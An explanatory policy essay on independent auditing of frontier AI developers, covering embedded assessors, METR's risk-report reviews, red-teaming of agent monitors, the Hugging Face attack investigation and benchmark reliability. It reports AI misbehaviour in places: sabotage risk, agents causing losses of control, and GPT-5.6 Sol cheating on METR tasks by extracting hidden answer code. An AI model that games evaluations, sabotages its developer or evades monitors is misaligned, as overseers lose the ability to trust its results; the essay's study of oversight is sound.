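On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded assessors, and spoke of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the November terms fall well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the list approaches someone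 from Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. This might well deter employees with safety concerns. Von Arx said that conversations with staff help assessors find their blind spots.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can ask the company for a statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most important for judging key safety claims.

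An assessor checking whether a test for deception works may need the test's transcripts more than the staff's messages. But Altman had not limited his pledge to narrow questions. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to employee-level or employee-like access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. On the published terms, OpenAI had not kept the September pledge by the end of November.

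Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, although he welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. He noted that the company linked the pilots to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so the pilots plausibly satisfy it. OpenAI may still intend them as a first step. It and Transluce have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

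### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's arguments about risk for a year before its staff began working inside the company. Its first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model might secretly work against its developer. METR used non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its conclusions. It broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but disputed some of the reasoning. It also warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

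In March 2026 METR (2026) published its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had given it unredacted. METR reviewed one version dated 11 February and another received on 3 March, and explained the differences between its two reviews. It expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the later version, and promised a new review if any differences materially affected its opinion. This precaution is useful because a company could otherwise have one document reviewed and publish another.

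METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

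A small survey can miss a minority view. For example, if a company asked 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 said no, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still think that it could. People may also be wrong about their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

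METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all the work. A company could show convincingly that its model can't replace its researchers and still be wrong about how fast the next models will arrive.

METR did not claim to have shown that the risk was high, and Anthropic's conclusion may still be true. But Anthropic's readers learned that a reviewer with access to the company's evidence found its argument inadequate. The review came out in May and covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the more capable Claude Mythos Preview for over two months.

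METR has also tried the same exercise with several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers can't see what was redacted, but they know that METR considered whether it mattered.

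### Testing the safeguards

Some assessors look for weaknesses in safeguards. METR reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sending one researcher. They too found several new vulnerabilities. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the computers they used never left the building. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but they did not verify this.

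At both companies, one or two outside researchers found flaws within about three weeks in systems that the developers' own experts had built. A few such exercises can't establish how many flaws remain, but they make it hard to argue that a developer can find every flaw alone. The outsiders also needed access inside the company, because a customer can't test a monitor that watches only the developer's own agents.

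Government institutes have produced similar evidence, also by agreement with the developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. Its experts, who included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, realised that the flaws were dangerous only after further analysis.

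The UK AI Security Institute has focused partly on biological misuse. OpenAI lists joint tests of its safeguards in this area among the results of its work with the two governments. The institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tried, although this took experts hours instead of minutes on some newer models. This is more useful than a pass or fail because it shows that safeguards are improving, but that none had kept out a skilled and patient team.

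Neither institute can make a developer take part in these tests, though the European Commission can. Even a developer willing to work with the institutes can decide how early to hand over a model and which versions to include. Much of what the public knows about CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent comes from OpenAI's description, written afterwards under a heading about stronger security.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

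After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Together they spent at most 18 working days there.

There was far more material than three people could read, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt was blunter on X, calling the agents' output "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that the field lacks good methods for understanding what agents are doing when they work together.

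An investigator who relies on an AI reader can only partly check its work. If agents sort through 50,000 messages and flag 500 as important, investigators can read all 500 and discard the false alarms. To look for important messages the agents missed, they can read a random 300 of the other 49,500. If they find none, then by the same rule of thumb as before, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the unflagged messages matter. Almost 500 important messages could still be unflagged, and one of them might explain how the attack began.

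Mother Jones fairly called the result "not exactly a complete study". But readers know about these weaknesses because the investigators reported them, and OpenAI's account of the attack would have been a poor substitute. As an audit, the investigation was better suited to confirming and correcting the main story than to showing that nothing else had happened.

The investigation was also limited to what OpenAI had invited the team to examine. California's Attorney General, who could issue a subpoena, later learned of the more than 80 losses of control.

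### Conclusions that readers cannot check

After the summer's test of its monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets and details that could help criminals. Embedded assessors add to the risk of leaks because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Reuters reports that companies worry about assessors taking such information to competitors. If assessors could publish whatever they saw, a developer's obvious response would be to show them less. Anthropic describes its arrangement as an exchange in which assessors get deep access to private information and provide the public with evidence and reasoned conclusions.

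An AI company's most valuable secrets are often the most relevant evidence. Apollo has to know how OpenAI trains its models to judge whether that training gives them a reason to subvert controls. A rule that protects training methods could therefore remove the evidence for the most important findings from the report.

A clean report tells readers less when the assessor has limited access or the developer can edit the findings. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem. An assessor with deep access would find it 80% of the time, and one with shallow access 30% of the time. Neither reports problems that don't exist. With deep access and freedom to publish, there is a 4% chance that a problem exists and the assessor misses it (20% of 20%), and an 80% chance that there is no problem. After a clean report, the chance of a problem is therefore 4 in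 84, or about 5%. With shallow access, it is 14 in 94, or about 15%. If the assessor has deep access but the developer can edit half of the bad findings until the report reads like a clean one, it is 12 in 92, or about 13%.

| Chance of a serious problem after a report that reads as clean | Assessor publishes freely | Developer can obscure half of the bad findings |
|---|---|---|
| Deep access | 5% | 13% |
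| Shallow access | 15% | 18% |

The public learns hardly more from a heavily edited report based on deep access than from an unedited report based on shallow access. The developer still gains a great deal from deep access, because it reads the full report and can fix what the assessor found.

An assessor can restore much of the value a report loses to redaction by saying when redactions have affected its conclusions. Readers can then trust reports that don't carry this warning. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. The developer gives up very little, since the assessor can give the warning without revealing the secret. METR's terms at Anthropic go further and let it say whether it thinks a redaction was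 justified. All of this depends on the assessor being willing to embarrass a company that decides whether to invite it back.

Some redactions could also expire. A company might withhold the details of a vulnerability for 90 days while it fixes the problem, then publish them. Trade secrets need protection for longer, but a second assessor could read the full report and say whether the evidence supports the public conclusion. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members can question management but are still part of OpenAI's own structure.

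Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner can keep most findings confidential because the examiner's agency can order the bank to act on them. METR has no such power over Anthropic. If METR's staff find a danger and Anthropic's managers disagree, METR's main option is to tell the public, so a redaction limits METR more than it would limit a bank examiner.

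## Can an auditor be independent of the company it audits?

A developer may never again give access to an assessor who publishes a damaging report, even if the assessor takes no orders from the developer and has the right to publish. A developer can influence assessors by paying them, choosing them, controlling their access, buying other services from them or hiring their staff. Assessors and developers may also share the same views because they work in the same small field.

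### Six kinds of dependence

Payment is the easiest of these to remove. METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, but accepts none from employees of frontier developers, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for assessing risks, so OpenAI did not pay it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a nonprofit can raise substantial funding for this work without charging the companies.

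Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. It generally asks the companies it evaluates for a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). If it did so in its pilot with OpenAI, OpenAI is paying it. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any other grant or investment from a company it evaluates. These rules stop a developer from buying a favorable report, but Apollo may still want that developer to hire it again.

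A developer that chooses its own assessor can get a lenient report without anyone being dishonest. Suppose five qualified assessors review the same evidence, and four would honestly find a model's safeguards inadequate while the fifth would honestly find them good enough. A developer that knows their past work can hire the fifth.

Refusing fees does not remove an auditor's fear of losing access. METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it run their models without paying. If a developer stopped providing them, donors could pay for the same amount of ordinary use, but nobody can buy access to an unreleased model. NPR describes the balance of power between developers and outside evaluators as lopsided.

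An auditor's other contracts can affect its independence as much as the audit fee. Anthropic has brought in the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation. Accenture also helps its own clients use Anthropic's models, under a partnership the two companies expanded in December 2025. Accenture's evaluators may do careful work, but a severe report could hurt that side of its business.

Staff also move between developers and assessors. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Such experience helps an assessor know where to look, but an assessor who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it. Barnes says in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR competes with developers for the same people. Apollo's published norms bar staff from evaluating a company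 in which they have a financial interest, but do not include the waiting period between jobs that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Auditors who work among a developer's staff may come to think like them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, worries that auditors will make friends with staff at Friday drinks. But he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and keeping them apart from staff would take that access away.

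An assessor's views can also bias it against a developer. METR warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and its donors presumably share that worry. A developer might fairly ask whether METR would notice evidence that a model is harmless as quickly as evidence that it is dangerous. Publishing methods and data helps readers spot bias in either direction.

### The Gujarat experiment

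The best evidence that an auditor's incentives affect its findings comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit, and they hired and paid a certified auditor to do it. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the regulator.

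Under the rules, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

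1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

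The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

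Under the new arrangements, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining the experiment.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues argue convincingly that this happened because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Honest reports therefore put the worst polluters at risk of these penalties but made little difference to plants slightly over the limit.

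The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which hints that this link mattered. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another, since higher pay without rechecks might have rewarded lazy auditors without improving their work. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment in its own rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

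### A market with a handful of clients

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants, whereas frontier AI has a few very large developers and a few small assessors with different skills. Some parts of the reform would therefore transfer to AI better than others.

| Part of the reform | What would carry over to frontier AI | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer could no longer pick the most lenient assessor | A draw might send a biology specialist to examine cybersecurity |
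| Fixed fee from a central fund | The developer could no longer reward or punish an assessor through its fee | A few companies would supply the whole fund and could lobby together over how it is run |
| Surprise rechecks | A second team could repeat a test on a saved copy of the same model | The second team would need the same secret access |
| Pay for accuracy | Rechecks could show which assessors report test scores accurately | No instrument can settle whether a risk is "low" |

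Losing a client matters more to an auditor in a small market. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so it might lose about 7% of its work if one plant left, while an AI assessor with four clients would lose 25%. It is therefore more important in AI than in Gujarat that the audited company not control the fee.

Rechecks might work better for AI than for factories in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. It is harder to find a second team with no ties to the first. METR's staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation for Redwood Research, so two organisations with different names may share people.

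Random assignment would need the most adaptation. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. For AI, a public body could choose at random among the assessors qualified in the relevant speciality. Even if only two organisations could examine a developer's monitoring system, a coin toss between them would take the choice away from the developer.

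Concern for their reputations may not be enough to keep a few well-known assessors honest. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American history suggests even very concentrated markets do not reliably produce honest reports without regulatory oversight.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five firms that audited most large American companies. Its clients included Enron, an energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Many of Andersen's staff worked permanently in Enron's headquarters, and Enron hired several executives from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

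Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following year a jury convicted its auditor, Andersen, of obstructing justice after Andersen staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. Andersen had a famous name to protect, but it still did not stand up to a valuable client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Besides creating the accounting oversight board, the Act barred auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit. It gave independent members of the client's board the power to hire the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years, and members of an audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a top finance job with the client.

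The company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation of auditors, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported it. When they wrote in 2013, they knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. The White House Accord has no equivalent of the ban on consulting or the waiting period.

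### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also rely on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired all broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also said the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's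 commitment to safety* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with this person to disappear.

The researchers dispute the company's account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he denies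 sharing any intellectual property, and the researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

Both accounts could be partly true. An engineer might discuss a model's design with an assessor because it affects safety, while the company considers the same conversation a leak. Anthropic's staff, for example, are not allowed to share model architecture with METR. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or used the rule as a pretext.

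Whichever account is right, other employees may decide that talking to an assessor is risky. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He is a party to the dispute, so this is weak evidence of the general mood at OpenAI. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but the company announced a new METR assessment in November.

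### Remedies and their costs

Gujarat's old audit system had certification, rotation and penalties for dishonest auditors, but it still failed. Plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the reports. This suggests that legislators should change who appoints and pays AI auditors before relying on other safeguards.

A common fund would be cheap by the industry's standards. If six developers had a combined revenue of $200 billion, a levy of 0.015% would provide $5 million a year to audit each of them. The main drawback is political, because whoever runs the fund decides which assessors stay in business. A government hostile to audits could underfund it, and the developers might demand seats on its board.

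Assigning assessors at random would force developers to show secrets to people they had not chosen. A developer could reasonably object to an assessor who had just left a rival, so the rules would have to allow some refusals. But if a developer could refuse four assessors out of five without giving reasons, it would in effect be choosing its own assessor again.

Accreditation could keep out assessors who lack the skills or have serious conflicts of interest. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 specialists in checking AI systems, who disagreed about who should do the accrediting. *Going pro?* concludes that accreditation is "not a silver bullet" and defines a third-party assessor as one with no contract with the company under review. By that definition, an auditor that a developer hires under the White House Accord is only a second party.

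Some of the strongest support for accreditation comes from firms that would profit from it. Desai, whose firm is accredited, recommends accreditation "where appropriate". Her other proposals are sensible, especially that assessors should disclose commercial ties before they start and let someone else review their work. But if lawmakers made existing accreditations compulsory, established audit firms could qualify at once, while a small nonprofit that knows frontier models better might need a year to complete the paperwork.

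Rotating auditors makes it harder for them to grow too close to a company's staff, but it also loses the knowledge they have built up. METR's team at Anthropic has to learn the company's internal tools before it can find much, and a replacement team would have to learn them from scratch. Replacing two of the six members each year would keep some of that knowledge, though the new members would also pick up the team's habits.

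Legal liability would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients, but a nonprofit auditor could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Fear of lawsuits might also lead assessors to write reports too cautious to be informative. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large audit firms from five to four. Frontier AI has few specialist assessors, so losing one to a lawsuit could remove an even larger share of its auditing capacity.

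Whistleblower laws could make it safer for employees to talk to assessors. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but it does not list outside assessors. Legislators could add approved assessors who have a duty of confidentiality. This would make it harder to fire an employee who had mishandled secrets, and courts would have to decide cases in which an employee had both mishandled secrets and reported a real danger.

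Researchers with no contract need a different kind of protection, because a developer may close their accounts or threaten to sue them for probing its product for flaws. A "safe harbour" would bar it from doing either to people who test in good faith. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted stronger protections of this kind, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which helped to organise it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said there that people who find flaws in AI models lack the established rules that security testers have about whom to tell and when.

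Independent researchers work without a developer's invitation, so they don't risk losing one as embedded assessors do. The main drawback of a safe harbour for these researchers is that criminals can pose as them, so developers would want testers to register or report their findings quickly. The safe harbour would also cover only products that outsiders can access, not the unreleased models that worry many assessors most.

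### When an audit is worse than none

Critics argue that weak audits give developers credibility they have not earned. This can happen even when the assessor makes no such claim. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the group that later became METR tested early versions of it under a confidentiality agreement. The group never had access to the final version, yet some people took its work for an audit.

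The Gujarat figures suggest how misleading a biased audit can be. Where plants chose their auditors, the auditors reported nearly 85% of all readings within the limits, but the engineers found only about 56%. At least a third of the auditors' passes were therefore false. If the plants in the reformed system were equally clean, only about 9% of passes there were false.

The false passes in Gujarat fooled few people, because the regulator, the auditors and the plants all knew that the reports were unreliable. Enron's investors did not know that its audits were unreliable. Most buyers of AI systems are in a similar position, since they would see an assessor's name without knowing what it had examined. Desai points out that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system.

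A weak audit does the most harm when it replaces a better check. Suppose a hospital's own tests would catch half of the serious faults in an AI system, and a certificate is based on tests that would catch only a tenth. If the hospital trusts the certificate and skips its own tests, the chance of catching a serious fault falls from 50% to 10%. If the hospital runs its own tests as well, and the two sets of tests miss faults independently, the chance rises to 55%.

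Legislators could make the same mistake as the hospital if they dropped a bill for thorough audits because developers had already hired auditors under the White House Accord. To judge whether those audits were an adequate substitute, legislators would need to know who chose and paid each auditor, what else the auditor sold to the developer, and what it was not allowed to examine.

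## Is there anything reliable to test against?

Even an independent auditor with full access needs a criterion for judging the evidence. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for a rigorous AI audit. An auditor could use the developer's own safety framework, a process standard, a fixed performance threshold or an overall judgement of risk, and a pass would mean something different in each case.

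| Criterion | What the auditor might report | What the public learns | What the public does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's framework | The developer ran every test it had promised | The developer kept its word | Whether the promises were any good |
| Process standard | The developer has trained staff, written procedures and records for testing biological risk | The company is organised to find and handle problems | What the tests found |
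| Fixed threshold | Novices using the model did at most five percentage points better than novices without it | The model met a limit that applies to every developer | Whether the test captures the real danger |
| Overall judgement | After reading all the evidence, the auditor considers the risk of catastrophe low | An informed outsider agrees with the developer | Whether another auditor would agree |

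An auditor can confirm that a developer followed a weak framework exactly. Suppose a framework says the company "will assess biological risk before each major release". Staff ask a new model ten textbook questions, file the answers and release the model. The company has kept its promise, and an honest auditor has to say so. The outside review in Anthropic's older framework was procedural in this way. Such a review can catch a company that breaks its promises, but it can't make a weak framework stronger.

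With a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the developer no longer writes the criterion, but the approach assumes that well-run organisations build safer systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method that examines both an organisation's processes and their results, using interviews and a rubric of good practice. They tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help, and found early signs that it was usable and revealed real problems. They did not test whether good processes cause good results, which they say would take long studies across many fields. The assumption is plausible, since a company that keeps no test records is unlikely to notice when results get worse. However, a company can follow excellent procedures and still run the wrong test.

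A fixed threshold would be the easiest criterion to enforce, because a court can decide whether a measurement exceeds a set number but would struggle to decide whether a risk is "low". Bogen thinks checks against a defined benchmark can be very effective at prompting action, such as keeping a product off the market, but warns against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry. A threshold is also less useful if the measurement is unreliable.

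### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds on half of tasks that length. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

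Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, one for each way of scoring these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
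|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The top of the second interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

METR counts cheating as a failure because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task honestly. But it has not shown that it can't, so this rule may understate what the model can do. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming either, but left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a loophole, which is an ability, but not the one METR set out to measure.

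Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would fall below the limit under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. Legislators could write the standard rule into the law, but then a model that cheated more would look less capable, and a developer hoping to stay under the limit would have less reason to stop the model from cheating.

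METR still reached an overall judgement. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but the scores came from the developer, and long-term trends do not reliably predict sudden jumps.

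### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Coding should be one of the easier abilities to measure, because a computer can run a model's program and check whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, became a standard coding test after OpenAI published it in August 2024. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI included it.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Its staff had examined 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. According to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. Most often, the marking program accepted only one way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked. In other cases it checked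 for features that the problem description never mentioned.

OpenAI had picked out 138 problems that gave its model trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test of 500. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore have scored no more than about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models had seen answers to the test problems during training. The problems came from public code that AI developers also use to train models, and every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. So a higher score could mean that a model was better at programming or that it remembered more of the answers.

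OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. One review found 200 broken tasks and another found 249. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but if only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 percentage points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. Some marking programs checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass, so errors could raise scores as well as lower them. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

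Some errors are too small to change a conclusion. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73% after discovering three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The correction would change whether the model exceeded a threshold of 83.8%, but not one of 80%.

OpenAI also deserves credit for finding and publishing the flaws, which it says are easier to detect now that AI agents can help check for them. But a legislature that had named SWE-bench Verified in a statute would have had to replace it in early 2026, and then replace the new benchmark as well.

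### A trial of biology help for novices

A written test can show that a model knows biology, but a person in a laboratory may not be able to use that knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well safeguards worked. The staff who marked the results did not know who had used AI.

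Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

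The trial therefore gives some evidence that written tests overstate how much AI helps a novice, but it does not show that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants completed them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results also soon became dated. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, got access to GPT-5 in August, and had Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. By publication on 18 February 2026, six months after the trial ended, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and that September it released Opus 5.5. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory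 board, but did not control the design.

The same statistical problem would affect the hypothetical trial of 200 volunteers described earlier, which measured a gap of nine points. The usual 95% range around that gap runs from about one point to 17, so an auditor enforcing a limit of five could not say with confidence whether the model exceeded it. Testing four times as many volunteers would roughly halve the width of this range, but it would cost four times as much. The developer might also be selling a different model by the time the trial finished.

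### Systems that behave well when someone tests them

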